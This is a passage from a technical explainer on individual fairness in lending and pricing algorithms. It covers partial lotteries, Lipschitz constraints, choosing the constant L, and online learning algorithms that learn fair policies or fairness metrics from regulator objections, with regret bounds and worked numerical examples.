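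The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can also be very unfair. If the two patients' chances of survival were 99% and 1%, the patient with the 1% chance might still win. Jain and colleagues accept the point and propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest candidates and draws lots only among those near the cut-off. The best fair policy is similar, since it decides with certainty for everyone far enough from the boundary.

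In *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, Vredenburgh (2025) argues that lotteries should not be limited to breaking ties, the use that most people accept. Vredenburgh uses Broome's account to argue that the thresholds that turn predictions into decisions are sometimes unfair.

Uncertainty is another reason to use a lottery, and it doesn't depend on Broome's theory. A score of 0.601 is an estimate, and a model trained on slightly different data might have put Ben above Ana. Jain and colleagues point out that in a common dataset for predicting income, 95% of people have recorded features that also occur among people with the opposite outcome. If the lender can't tell who is the better risk, some of the profit it seems to lose by using a lottery may never have existed.

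One study tested partial lotteries on Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people. The aim was to help those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year, and there were places for a quarter of the people. Giving every place to those with the highest predicted risk reached the right people about 63% of the time. Giving half the places to the eighth of people at highest predicted risk, and the rest by lottery among the next quarter, reduced this by only 0.8%.

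Lotteries can also stop the same people from being rejected everywhere. If every lender buys its scores from the same company, Ben will be just below the cut-off at all of them. In simulations by Jain and colleagues with at least three decision-makers, a partial lottery that lowered expected benefit by 2% reduced the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20%.

However, the best place for a lottery is not necessarily near the cut-off. Jain and colleagues also trained 11 models on different samples of the Swiss data, gave places outright to people every model selected, and drew lots among those on whom the models disagreed. With one type of model, the loss was 0.2%, compared with 0.6% for a lottery of the same size near the cut-off. The Lipschitz condition does not depend on such disagreement. Under it, Ana and Ben face a lottery because they are close to the boundary,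 even if the lender has thousands of records of people like them and knows their risks precisely.

Research funders including the Swiss National Science Foundation and the New Zealand Health Research Council already use partial lotteries. Many of these lotteries accept everyone in the top tier, reject everyone in the bottom tier and draw lots in the middle one. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) criticises this design because a small change in a reviewer's score can move an applicant to another tier, which brings back the arbitrariness that the lottery was meant to remove. The Swiss unemployment lottery has the same weakness. It has places for half the people in the draw, so their average chance is one half, but anyone just above the draw has a chance of 1. A Lipschitz policy avoids this jump because a person's chance rises gradually to 1.

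### The case against lotteries

The simplest objection is that a lottery is arbitrary to the person who loses it. Ben can improve his finances, but he has no control over the draw. Jain and colleagues reply that human decisions are already inconsistent. Judges disagree with each other about the same case, and the same judge may decide similar cases differently. Unlike a designed lottery, this inconsistency doesn't give people chances in proportion to their claims, and bias can concentrate the bad outcomes on particular groups.

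The argument from claims is also less convincing for loans than for kidneys. Claims compete only when a good is scarce, and a bank with enough capital can lend to every applicant who is likely to repay. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice because a court must judge each defendant without comparing them with others. Someone could say the same about credit. The argument from uncertainty applies even when a bank has plenty of capital, so it is the better defence of lotteries in lending.

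Repeat applications cause a more practical problem. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, note that even a randomised classifier that is right 99% of the time will probably make a mistake within a few hundred attempts. In lending, anyone with a small chance can keep applying. Suppose L = 5 and two people with scores 0.02 apart have chances of 0.1 and 0.2, the largest difference the condition allows. If both apply up to six times and the lender makes a new draw each time, their chances of getting a loan are 47% and 74%. The difference grows from 10 percentage points to 27, although every decision satisfies the condition. People with time to keep applying also gain an advantage over those without it.

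The lender can prevent this by drawing a single random number, keeping it, and approving everyone whose chance is at least that high. Wu and colleagues prove that this threshold preserves the Lipschitz condition, but it makes the number of approvals much less predictable. With 200 applicants spread evenly across the lottery band, separate draws would typically give between about 94 and 106 approvals, while a single threshold would make every number from 0 to 200 about equally likely.

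A separate fixed number for each file would make the total steadier, but Wu and colleagues show that similar people would then often get opposite decisions. They propose a compromise that usually gives similar files the same number and dissimilar files different numbers. This keeps the total close to what the lender expects and weakens the fairness guarantee only modestly.

If the lender keeps any one number permanently, it creates a cut-off again. If the single threshold falls between Ana's chance and Ben's, she will always get a loan and he never will. The lender can say the threshold might have fallen anywhere, but this is little comfort to Ben after repeated refusals. Drawing a new number every few months would limit both problems but not solve them.

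Gradual chances limit how much an applicant can gain from a small lie. Under the cut-off rule, Ben could go from certain refusal to certain approval by exaggerating his income enough to raise his score by 0.002. With L = 5, the same lie would raise his chance of approval by one percentage point. Wu and colleagues mention this protection against manipulation as another reason to treat similar people similarly.

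Finally, under Regulation B, a lender must give its principal reasons for a refusal if the applicant asks, and failing to reach a qualifying score isn't a sufficient reason. The usual reasons, such as high debts, explain a refusal well when the applicant had a 5% chance of a loan, but they explain almost nothing when the applicant had a 95% chance and lost the draw, because nearly everyone with the same debts got a loan. An honest notice would have to give the applicant's chance, the features that kept it below 100% and the result of the draw. This would tell the applicant more than most refusals do, but it is unclear whether a lost draw can count as a principal reason.

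### Similar prices for similar customers

Lotteries are necessary only because approval is all or nothing. A seller can vary a price gradually, so it can treat similar customers similarly without a lottery. *Utility Fairness in Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2023) studies a seller that sets a personal price for each customer and learns from who buys. Such pricing is controversial, and China, for example, bans using recommendation algorithms to set unreasonable price differences based on people's preferences and past purchases.

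Chen and colleagues measure similarity by baseline utility, which is how much a customer values the product before taking the price into account. Customers with similar baseline utilities must get similar prices. If u(x) is the baseline utility of a customer with features x, the condition has the same form as the one for lending:

|price(x) − price(x')| ≤ L · |u(x) − u(x')| for every two customers x and x'.

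Suppose a customer buys with probability u − bp, where p is the price and b measures how strongly price puts people off. Expected revenue, p(u − bp), is highest at a price of u/(2b), which rises linearly in u with slope 1/(2b). The fairness condition has no effect unless L is smaller than this slope. In that case the best fair price is still linear in u, but with slope L, and the average customer pays the same as without the condition.

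For example, if b is 0.01 and u is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, the prices that maximise revenue run from $30 to $50.

| Rule | Lowest price | Highest price | Revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | $30 | $50 | $16.33 |
| L = 25, half the unconstrained slope | $35 | $45 | $16.25 |
| L = 0, one price for everybody | $40 | $40 | $16.00 |

Halving the slope costs the seller about 8 cents per customer, a quarter of what it gains from personal prices. In general, the share of that gain it loses is (1 − 2bL)², which reaches zero at L = 1/(2b). A moderately loose condition therefore costs the seller nothing, because its preferred prices never jump. The lender's preferred rule does jump, so loosening the condition reduces its loss but never eliminates it as long as there are applicants close to the boundary.

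The fairness condition lowers the price for customers who value the product most and raises it for those who value it least, with the lowest price rising from $30 to $35. If customers with low baseline utility mostly have little money, the fair prices favour richer customers.

Learning is also slower. Chen and colleagues prove that under their fairness condition, regret grows like T^(2/3) in the worst case instead of the usual √T, and that their algorithm achieves this rate. Ignoring constants, regret after a million customers would be about 10,000 instead of 1,000.

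### Choosing L

A lender or regulator can choose L from the largest jump in chances that it will tolerate, or from the largest loss. It is best to calculate both:

1. Fix the distance and its units.
2. Pick a difference between two files that nobody would consider important, and decide how far apart the two people's chances may be. Dividing the permitted gap in chances by the distance gives the largest acceptable L.
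3. Decide how much the lender can afford to lose per applicant. Solve the linear program for past applicants at several values of L, and find the smallest L at which the loss is affordable.
4. If the L from step 3 is no higher than the one from step 2, any value between them is acceptable, and the lower one gives applicants the most protection. Otherwise, someone has to accept a larger jump or a larger loss.

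Step 3 has a shortcut when there is only one feature. Let m be the increase in the reward gap per unit of score, and let g be the density of applicants at the boundary, which is 1 when scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the density is roughly constant across the lottery band, the cost is about g × m/(24L²). To keep the cost at or below c, L must be at least √(g × m/(24c)).

Suppose that scores for the same person often vary by 0.01 from one week to the next, and that the regulator wants such a difference to change the chance of approval by at most 5 percentage points. Then L can be at most 5. Suppose also that the lender is willing to lose up to $1 per applicant and that its reward gap rises by $1,000 per unit of score. Then L must be at least √(1,000/24), or about 6.5. The two requirements conflict, so either the lender accepts a loss of $1.67 per applicant or the regulator accepts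 a change of about 6.5 percentage points.

If they can't agree, there is a good reason to prioritize the tolerated jump. Suppose the lender's profits and losses on every loan double, but it still refuses to lose more than $1 per applicant. The L it needs rises from 6.5 to 9.1, and applicants whose scores differ by 0.01 may now have chances 9 percentage points apart, although they are as similar as before.

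## Learning the policy from the outcomes of its own decisions

A new lender doesn't know its expected profit on each applicant. It has to estimate profits from the loans it makes and also learn who applies, because the best fair policy depends on both. Xue and colleagues give two algorithms for this problem. In both, the lender knows the distance and L from the start, and rewards are linear with unknown weights.

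A lender that knows the distance and L can guarantee fairness from the first applicant on. If its estimates are badly wrong, it loses money but can still satisfy the fairness condition exactly, because the condition doesn't involve profit. For example, if the lender thinks its decision boundary is at 0.7 when it is really at 0.6, the chance of approval rises from 0 to 1 in the wrong place, but no faster than L allows.

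### The greedy algorithm

A greedy algorithm acts on its current best estimates and doesn't deliberately explore. Xue and colleagues' version is greedy except for an opening phase of coin tosses:

1. For a set number of applicants, ignore the file and toss a fair coin.
2. For each decision, estimate the weights from the applicants who got that decision.
3. Use these weights to estimate the reward gap of everyone who has applied so far, including those declined, and compute the best fair policy with the linear program and the boundary method.
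4. Keep this policy until the number of applicants has doubled, then repeat steps 2 and 3.

Step 2 uses ridge regression. Write z for an applicant's features with a 1 placed in front, which gives the model a constant term, and y for the reward. The estimated weights for a decision are

(λI + Σ zzᵀ)⁻¹ Σ zy,

where I is the identity matrix and the sums run over the applicants who got that decision. The number λ pulls the weights towards zero, which matters only while there are few cases. Xue and colleagues set it to 1. A lender can skip the regression for declined applicants because declining always earns nothing.

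In the experiments, the coin phase lasts 2⌈√(T log 4T)⌉ rounds, where T is the total number of decisions and the brackets mean rounding up. The lender therefore has to set T in advance.

| Total decisions | Decided by coin | Share | Linear programs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 186 | 18% | 3 |
| 8,192 | 584 | 7% | 4 |
| 32,768 | 1,244 | 4% | 5 |

The coin phase is expensive. For the lender whose expected profit is 1,000 × (score − 0.6) dollars, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and L = 5, the best fair policy earns about $78 per applicant. Deciding by coin toss loses $50 per applicant, so each toss costs about $128. The tosses cost about $160,000 over 32,768 decisions, or 6% of what the best fair policy would earn, and about $24,000 over 1,024 decisions, or 30%.

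Updating only when the data double greatly reduces computation with little loss. The lender never uses a policy for more applicants than it had already seen when it computed that policy, so the underlying estimates are never very out of date. With 32,768 decisions, the last update comes at applicant 19,920 and requires solving a linear program that covers 19,919 people and about 198 million pairs. Solving a new linear program for every applicant would be impractical.

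### How lotteries supply the data

Greedy algorithms can get stuck, because a lender that wrongly declines people never sees the repayments that would reveal the mistake. But *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) proves that with two arms and linear rewards, the greedy algorithm is asymptotically optimal if the contexts are diverse enough. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that under diversity conditions, the greedy algorithm almost matches the best regret any algorithm can achieve on the same problem, averaged over the possible values of the unknown weights.

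The Lipschitz condition provides some of this diversity itself. Because chances can't jump between similar applicants, some applicants near the boundary must face a lottery, and the lender sees how both decisions turn out for similar people. Xue and colleagues prove that every policy their algorithm can produce gives a fixed share of possible files a chance that is close to neither 0 nor 1, as long as the estimated boundary runs through the interior of the range of possible files. The information about each decision therefore keeps growing in proportion to the number of applicants. The best fair policy uses lotteries too, so the lender loses nothing extra by exploring this way.

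The coin phase is meant to put the estimated boundary in the right region. If the lender wrongly estimated that every loan loses money, the best fair policy under those estimates would be to decline everyone, with no lottery to correct the mistake. Such an error is very unlikely after enough coin tosses. Xue and colleagues could instead have restricted the estimates to a permitted range, but the lender would then need to know limits on the true weights beforehand.

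The amount of exploration depends on L. When L is large, the randomisation band is narrow, and the guaranteed share of applicants who get each decision falls in proportion to 1/L. When L is very small, the guaranteed share is proportional to L. Suppose L = 0.5 and the lender gives applicants at its boundary of 0.6 no chance of approval. The best possible applicant then has only a 0.2 chance of approval, and the lender approves 4% of all applicants. At L = 0, the lender could decline everyone and learn nothing.

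All of this requires people to be in the band. Xue and colleagues' guarantee for the greedy algorithm assumes that every feature is continuous and every combination of features occurs, which a file with yes-or-no features can't satisfy. Suppose the file contains only a grade of 0, 0.5 or 1, and L = 5. The grades are so far apart that the Lipschitz condition doesn't restrict the lender. After the coin phase, the lender estimates that it would lose $5 on each applicant with a grade of 0.5, although it would really earn $10. It declines them all and lends only to people with a grade of 1, whose repayments reveal very little about the middle grade. The lender could therefore miss out on $10 from each of these applicants indefinitely.

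### The optimistic algorithm

For files like these, Xue and colleagues use an optimistic algorithm, also called an upper confidence bound method, which is a common approach to bandits. The lender considers all the weights that fit its data reasonably well and acts on whichever would make it the most money. In the example, the data may not rule out a profit of $20 on the middle grade, so an optimistic lender would approve these applicants and learn the true figure from their repayments. If it were a loss, the data would soon rule out a profit and the lender would stop approving them.

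The policy is hard to compute because each candidate set of weights has its own best fair policy, and the usual confidence region, an ellipsoid, contains infinitely many candidates. Xue and colleagues replace the ellipsoid with a slightly larger region that has flat sides. With d features, each decision has d + 1 weights, including the constant, and its region has 2(d + 1) corners.

The lender only has to check the corners of each decision's region. For any fixed policy, the expected reward is a linear function of the weights. The reward of the best fair policy is the largest of these linear functions, so it is convex, and its value between two points never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. A convex function on a region with flat sides therefore reaches its maximum at a corner. The lender solves one linear program for each pair of corners, one from each decision's region,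 and keeps the policy from the pair with the highest expected reward. There are 4(d + 1)² pairs, which is 16 for one feature, 64 for three and 484 for ten.

The optimistic algorithm also updates more often, because it recomputes the policy whenever a measure of the information about either decision doubles. For 32,768 decisions, three features and λ = 1, Xue and colleagues' formula allows up to 127 updates and about 8,100 linear programs, compared with five for the greedy algorithm. But the optimistic algorithm's coin phase is shorter, at 364 rounds instead of 1,244.

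This algorithm works for continuous features, discrete features or a mix of both, but no feature may be an exact weighted sum of the others and a constant. Data with a separate yes-or-no feature for each race breaks this rule, because those features always add up to one. The lender can drop one of them, but would then also have to adjust the distance. Without that adjustment, under the ℓ1 norm, people of the dropped race would be at distance 1 from otherwise identical people of any other race, while two such people of different remaining races would still be at distance 2 from each other. The lender also has to supply limits on the size of the weights and on how noisy the rewards are.

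### How fast regret grows

Both algorithms have the same guarantee. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than

√T with up to three features, and

√T + T^((d−2)/(d−1)) with d features, when d is four or more.

The √T loss comes from having to learn the weights, and an unconstrained lender incurs it too. After n applicants, the estimated weights are typically wrong by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and the estimated boundary is misplaced by a similar amount. Xue and colleagues show that the resulting loss per decision is at most proportional to this error. Summing 1/√n over T applicants gives about 2√T.

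The other term comes from having to learn who applies. The best chance at each point on the boundary depends on the balance between profitable and unprofitable people nearby. With d features, the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so dividing it into small patches, with m along each side, gives m^(d−1) patches. Once m reaches n^(1/(d−1)), each patch contains only about one of the n applicants so far, which is too few for the lender to estimate the balance there. Chances can change by only about L/m across a patch of this size, so the lender loses an amount proportional to 1/m, or n^(−1/(d−1)), per decision by ignoring such fine detail. Adding up this loss over T applicants gives the term T^((d−2)/(d−1)). With three features the exponent is 1/2, the same as for learning the weights, and with four or more it is larger.

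The table shows the larger of the two terms for 32,768 decisions, before multiplying by constants.

| Features | Growth of regret | Total at T = 32,768 | Average per decision | Growth in T needed to halve the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | T^(1/2) | 181 | 0.006 | 4 times |
| 4 | T^(2/3) | 1,024 | 0.031 | 8 times |
| 5 | T^(3/4) | 2,435 | 0.074 | 16 times |
| 10 | T^(8/9) | About 10,300 | 0.315 | 512 times |

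When scores x are spread evenly and the reward gap is x − 1/2, perfect unconstrained decisions earn only 0.125 more per applicant than treating everybody alike. An average regret of 0.315 is therefore a useful guarantee only if the constant in front of it is small. Reducing average regret to 0.01 takes a million decisions with four features and 10¹⁸ with ten.

The growth would be even faster if the lender had to learn a separate chance for every possible file. The exponent would then be (d−1)/d, and with four features the figure would be 2,435 instead of 1,024. The chances on the boundary determine all the others, so the lender has one less dimension to learn. The lender can also compress the files. In their tests on real records, Xue and colleagues reduce each file to three numbers.

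### Why no fair algorithm can do much better

Xue and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that satisfies the condition in every round can improve on these rates in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof applies even to a lender that already knows every applicant's expected profit. In their construction, the reward gap is always x₁ − 1/2, where x₁ is the first feature, so an unconstrained lender would approve everyone with x₁ above 1/2 and have no regret. A fair lender still has regret because it doesn't know the population.

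With one feature, the proof compares two populations. In both, half of the applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the rest cluster around 0.375 and 0.625. One population has slightly more people in the upper cluster, and the other has slightly more in the lower one. Suppose L = 0.5. The chance of approval can then rise by at most 0.5 between the lowest score and the highest, so it can run from 0 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 1, or over a range in between. The lender should choose the highest range if the upper cluster is larger, because the average applicant is then profitable, and the lowest range if the lower cluster is larger.

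Suppose the larger cluster contains 50.5% of the clustered applicants and one unit of reward is $1,000. Choosing the wrong direction costs the lender about 31 cents per applicant, or about $3,100 over 10,000 applicants. Even after seeing all 10,000, a lender that goes by which cluster looks larger would be wrong about a quarter of the time. In general, if the imbalance is around 1/√T, the lender can't reliably detect it within T applicants, so it loses an amount proportional to 1/√T on each decision and to √T in total.

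More exploration wouldn't help here, because the lender sees every applicant's file whether or not it approves the loan. Its decisions therefore don't affect how much it learns about the population.

With three or more features, the proof divides the boundary into many patches, each with a small imbalance in one direction or the other. The patches are far enough apart for the lender to adjust the chances on each one separately, so it has to learn the direction for every patch. But the number of patches grows with the number of decisions, T, and each patch has too few applicants for the lender to learn its direction reliably. With four features and 32,768 decisions, there are about 32 patches along each side of the boundary, ignoring constants, and 32,768 in total, or one per applicant. The losses on the patches add up to T^(2/3).

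### Simulated regret

Xue and colleagues ran the greedy algorithm on artificial populations for 1,024 to 32,768 decisions, with 50 repetitions at each length. They didn't test the optimistic algorithm. The main experiments used one to four features and L = 0.5, and each decision was best for half of the people. They plotted total regret against T with logarithmic scales on both axes, so the slope of the line is the exponent.

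The slopes were generally close to 0.5, even with four features, where the worst case is 2/3. Xue and colleagues suggest that this is because the populations were symmetric. The best fair policy gave everybody on the boundary a chance of one half, so the lender didn't have to learn a chance that varied along the boundary.

The coin phase may be another reason. Its length grows from 186 rounds in the shortest experiments to 1,244 in the longest, a slope of 0.55. If most of the regret comes from coin tosses, total regret will have a slope near 0.5 however well the later policies perform.

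An experiment with varying L fits this explanation. With two features and L from 0.25 to 4, the slopes were all about 0.53, and total regret was higher for larger L. The best fair policy earns more per decision than tossing a coin, by about 0.03 at L = 0.25 and about 0.12 at L = 4, so each toss adds more regret when the condition is looser. Regret as a share of what the best fair policy earns was similar for every L. Coin tosses would produce this too, because tossing a coin earns nothing on average in these populations.

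To test the harder case, Xue and colleagues built a population in which the best chance varies along the boundary. One feature has six categories, and the higher categories are more profitable. Three other features are continuous and divide the population into 64 cells. Each cell has one region where the upper three categories are more common and another where the lower three are, and the arrangement of these regions varies randomly between cells. Even approximating the best fair policy took a linear program with 1,647,750 unknowns. The slope was 0.645, close to the theoretical 2/3.

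This is better evidence for the second term in the regret, because coin tosses alone would give a slope of only 0.55. The close match with 2/3 may be partly luck, because the patches in the worst case become finer as T grows, whereas this population had the same 64 cells at every T. The greedy algorithm's guarantee also does not cover this experiment, because of the six-category feature. The algorithm could still learn because L was so low that applicants in all six categories could face a lottery.

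Xue and colleagues also compared individual learned policies with the best fair policy, using the two-feature population in which approval is better for 31.5% of people. The best fair policy earns about 0.012 more per decision than declining everyone. With 8,192 decisions, the final learned policy earned 0.000554 less per decision than the best fair policy, a shortfall of 4.5% of that gain. With 16,384 decisions, the shortfall was 0.0000294, or 0.2% of the gain.

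The improvement is larger than we would expect from the theory. The final policies were computed at applicants 4,680 and 13,680, so the available data had nearly tripled rather than doubled. Even so, a shortfall proportional to 1/√n would have fallen by only about 40%. The figures appear to come from one experiment at each length, so chance may explain some of the difference.

In the same population, each toss in the coin phase adds about 0.105 to the regret, so the 584 tosses in the shorter experiment add about 61. A shortfall of 5.54 × 10⁻⁴ on each remaining decision would add only about 4. The earlier policies were probably worse than the final one, but the coin tosses still probably caused most of the regret.

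### Limits of the guarantees

The regret guarantees hold for a fixed L below some ceiling, which Xue and colleagues don't specify. Their result that the loss from the fairness constraint falls like 1/L² holds only for L above a certain floor. A lender therefore can't assume that both results apply to its own L. It also can't use the regret formula to predict how regret changes as L rises, because the constants depend on L. For large L, the information guaranteed by the greedy algorithm's proof shrinks like 1/L³, so the guarantee weakens as the loss from the fairness constraint falls.

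The proof that no algorithm can do better covers only the ℓ1 distance and L below 1. It relies on the lender being able to move everyone's chances up or down together, but at L = 5 the chance already rises from 0 to 1 within the range of scores, so learning may well be easier. If the lender with its boundary at 0.6 misplaces it by 0.02, it loses 20 cents per applicant, the same as with an ordinary cut-off. If it misplaces the boundary by 0.01, it loses only 5 cents. Because the loss falls with the square of the error, regret after the coin phase could grow as slowly as log T. A coin phase of more than √T rounds would then be the lender's main source of loss, and a shorter one might be better.

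Applying a learned policy can also be slow, because the ℓ1 distance can require solving a mixed-integer program for each new applicant on the unprofitable side. After the last update in a run of 32,768 decisions with three features, that program has 59,757 binary variables. Xue and colleagues don't give an evaluation method for other distances.

Both algorithms assume that the lender sees each outcome before making the next decision, but a borrower may take years to repay. A lender that waits for complete outcomes could make thousands of loans by coin toss before it has enough data for its first estimate. The algorithms also assume that applicants always come from the same population and that the weights never change. Because updates come only when the data double, a lender whose last update was at applicant 19,920 would keep the same greedy policy until applicant 39,840, even if a recession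 began the next day.

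## Learning when nobody can write the measure down

Both algorithms from Xue and colleagues need the distance before the first application arrives, but *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) notes that similarity measures for particular tasks are rarely available. A lender can try to learn the distance before it starts lending, as Olson and colleagues do by asking which of two people is more like a third. It can also start without one and change its policy when someone objects. Gillen and colleagues proposed this for a regulator who can't state a formula but "knows unfairness when he sees it".

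### How the program learns from objections

In Gillen and colleagues' setting, k applicants arrive in each round. The program sets a chance for each of them, draws one applicant using those chances and observes the reward from that person. A regulator, whom they call a fairness oracle, then names every pair in the round whose chances differ by more than the distance between the two applicants, but doesn't say by how much. The guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses the applicants, so they don't have to come from a stable population.

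The regulator's judgements must follow a Mahalanobis distance, ‖Ax − Ax'‖, with an unknown matrix A. Its square is linear in the entries of G = AᵀA. For example, if two applicants differ by 0.3 in income and 0.1 in debt, the squared distance between them is

0.09 G₁₁ + 0.03 G₁₂ + 0.03 G₂₁ + 0.01 G₂₂.

The coefficients are known, so the program only has to learn the four entries of G, or d² entries with d features. But it is never given a distance, and at most it finds out whether a guess was too large.

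Each round has five steps:

1. For every pair of applicants, guess the squared distance and take the square root. Each pair of positions in the list, such as first and second, has its own estimator.
2. Estimate each applicant's expected reward from past rewards and add a margin for uncertainty, so that the estimates are optimistic.
3. Solve the linear program for the chances that maximise these optimistic rewards, letting each pair's chances differ by at most the guessed distance.
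4. Draw an applicant, observe the reward and get the regulator's list of violations.
5. If the regulator named a pair, tell its estimator that the guess was too large. If the regulator didn't name the pair and its chances differ by exactly the guessed distance, tell the estimator that the guess was not too large. In all other cases, return the estimator to its state before the round.

The estimator is an algorithm that Lobel and colleagues published in 2017. With m unknowns, its estimates are off by more than ε at most about m log(m/ε) times, although it never observes the size of its errors.

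### One round with three applicants

Suppose Iris, Jonas and Kira apply to a lender that may approve any number of people in a round. The lender expects to earn $200 on Iris and to lose $50 on Jonas and $120 on Kira. Assume that these estimates are correct. Under the guessed distances, the linear program gives Iris an approval probability of 1, Jonas 0.7 and Kira 0.3.

| Pair | Guessed distance | True distance | Difference in chances | Regulator | Feedback to the estimator |
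|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris and Jonas | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Objects | The guess was too large |
| Jonas and Kira | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Doesn't object | The guess was not too large |
| Iris and Kira | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.7 | Doesn't object | None |

The guess of 0.9 for the distance between Iris and Kira was too large, but the lender can't tell. Their chances differ by only 0.7, because the limits through Jonas allow no more. Since the regulator doesn't object, the lender learns that the true distance is at least 0.7, but not whether it is less than 0.9.

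The lender expects to earn $129. With the true distances, the best fair policy would give chances of 1, 0.8 and 0.25 and earn $130. The lender allowed too large a difference for one pair, which violated the condition, and too small a difference for another, which lowered its expected earnings. In the next round, three new applicants take the same positions in the list, and the lender estimates their distances using the information gathered so far about G.

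### Why learning the distance can conflict with earning money

Suppose there is only one unknown distance, and its true value is 0.2, but the lender knows only that it lies between 0 and 1. An optimistic lender would use the largest value it hasn't ruled out, because that leaves it the most freedom to pursue profit. It would start at 1, and each objection would rule out very little. If the lender lowered its value by 0.01 after each objection, it would commit 80 violations before reaching 0.2.

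A lender that wants to learn quickly guesses the middle of the remaining range instead. It would try 0.5 and 0.25, get an objection each time, and then try 0.125 and get none. After seven guesses the remaining range is less than 0.01 wide. But a guess like 0.125 is stricter than necessary, which costs the lender money, and regulators don't object to guesses that are too strict.

Gillen and colleagues' program is optimistic about rewards but not about distances. Their proof shows that every bad guess about a distance either produces feedback or does no harm:

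- If two people's chances differ by more than the true distance plus ε, the guess was too large by more than ε. The regulator names the pair, so the estimator gets feedback on a large mistake, and it can make only a limited number of those.
- If a guess is too small and limits the policy, the two chances differ by exactly the guessed distance and the regulator doesn't object. The estimator gets feedback here too, so large mistakes of this kind are also limited in number.
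- If a guess doesn't limit the policy, correcting it upwards wouldn't change the solution to the linear program, so the lender loses nothing by getting no feedback.

Small mistakes remain, but they are cheap. Tightening the limit on one pair by ε costs at most kε in reward when no applicant is worth more than 1, and there are fewer than k² pairs. Ignoring constants, the total regret is therefore at most

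k²d² log(d/ε) + k³εT + d√T log T.

The first term bounds the regret from rounds with large mistakes about distances, the second from small mistakes, and the third from learning the rewards. Setting ε to 1/(k³T) keeps the second term at about 1, so regret grows like k²d² log T + d√T, up to logarithmic factors. At most about k²d² log(d/ε) pairs have a violation larger than ε.

With three applicants per round, three features and a million rounds, this formula gives about 1,500 violations, and d√T is 3,000. With ten applicants and ten features, it gives about 230,000 violations, and d√T is 10,000. Learning the distance is then by far the larger part, although its share shrinks as T grows. The version with several approvals per round has the same limit on violations but a higher limit on regret.

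The regulator has to check all 45 pairs in a round of ten applicants and report every violation, however small. If the regulator overlooks Iris and Jonas, their estimator receives false feedback that 0.3 was not too large, and the limit on its mistakes no longer holds. Gillen and colleagues left open whether a program could learn from a regulator who reports only some violations, or whose judgements don't fit any distance.

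### An auditor who names one pair

Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, answered much of this question. In each round, their auditor looks at the chances the program gave and names one pair of people it treated too differently, if there is one. The auditor ignores violations below a set size. The distance implied by the auditor's judgments only has to be non-negative and the same in both directions. It can break the triangle inequality and change from round to round.

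The program predicts whether each applicant will repay, using a random mixture of simple classifiers, without estimating the distance. Afterwards it receives data on whether each applicant, including those it declined, would have repaid. Its regret counts errors, and declining someone who would have repaid counts as much as approving someone who defaults.

Bechavod and colleagues turn objections into ordinary training data. Suppose the auditor objects that Iris had too much better a chance than Jonas. The program adds C imaginary copies of Iris who default and C imaginary copies of Jonas who repay. If their chances are p and p', the expected number of errors on these copies is

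C × p + C × (1 − p') = C × (1 + p − p').

The program can reduce these errors only by narrowing the gap between Iris and Jonas, so any standard online learning algorithm designed to limit errors will also work toward fairness.

C has to be large enough for fairness to outweigh accuracy. Bechavod and colleagues set it to at least (k + 1)/ε, where ε is now the margin between the violations the auditor reports and the stricter standard the best fair policy has to meet. With three applicants and a margin of 0.1, C is 40, so the program adds 80 imaginary applicants to the three real ones. Narrowing the gap by 0.1 then avoids four errors on the imaginary applicants, more than the three errors the program could make on the real ones.

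With this method, both the regret and the number of rounds with a violation grow like √T. Violations grow faster than the log T of Gillen and colleagues' method, but the auditor's job is much easier. If applicants do come from a stable population, the average of all the policies used so far is also nearly fair to new applicants. Ignoring constants, after 10,000 rounds the gap between two people's chances exceeds what the auditor would tolerate by more than 0.1 in at most a tenth of random pairs.

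### When good predictions hide violations

The √T limit on violations depends on an assumption that Bechavod and colleagues added in January 2022, after finding an error in their original proof. The method controls a combined total of prediction errors and unfairness penalties, measured relative to the best fair policy. Each round with a violation adds at least 1 to this total, but a round without a violation subtracts 1 if the program makes one fewer error than the best fair policy. A thousand such subtractions could therefore offset a thousand violations and keep the total low.

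The program can outdo the best fair policy because it can change its rule from one round to the next, whereas the best fair policy is a single rule that has to be fair to the applicants in every round. Bechavod and colleagues assume that the program has no such advantage across the rounds without violations. They consider this reasonable when the applicants in different rounds are alike, but the assumption may not hold when the applicants differ.

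*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) removes the assumption by letting the penalty change. The penalty starts at zero, rises when auditors report violations and can fall when they don't. A fixed penalty has to be chosen before anyone knows how strict the auditors are. If it is too low, the program may keep making decisions that the auditors report as violations, and if it is too high, the regret is larger than necessary.

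The proof allows for the worst case, in which the program's predictions are better than the best fair policy's in every round. Let V be the number of rounds with a violation. Leaving out constants, the following holds for any number λ above zero:

λV ≤ T + λ²√T.

The T on the right is the largest advantage in accuracy that the program could have. Dividing by λ gives V ≤ T/λ + λ√T. The right-hand side is smallest when λ is T^(1/4), which limits V to about T^(3/4), while regret grows only like √T. The lender can also accept more regret to reduce the bound on V, for example by letting both grow like T^(2/3). According to Bechavod, the best earlier result for an efficient algorithm was T^(7/9) for both.

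### Seeing only the loans that were made

These methods for auditors assume that the lender finds out whether everybody would have repaid, including the people it declined. Bechavod and Roth drop this assumption. They use the same imaginary copies, but they also change how the program counts errors:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0 | 1 |
| Declined | ½ | ½ |

The lender can always fill in the right number, because it sees whether the loans it makes are repaid and counts one half for each applicant it refuses. This change doesn't affect which policy is best, because it only halves the difference between approving and refusing each applicant. Approval is better than refusal by one half for someone who would repay, and worse by one half for someone who would default. With the usual count, both differences would be 1.

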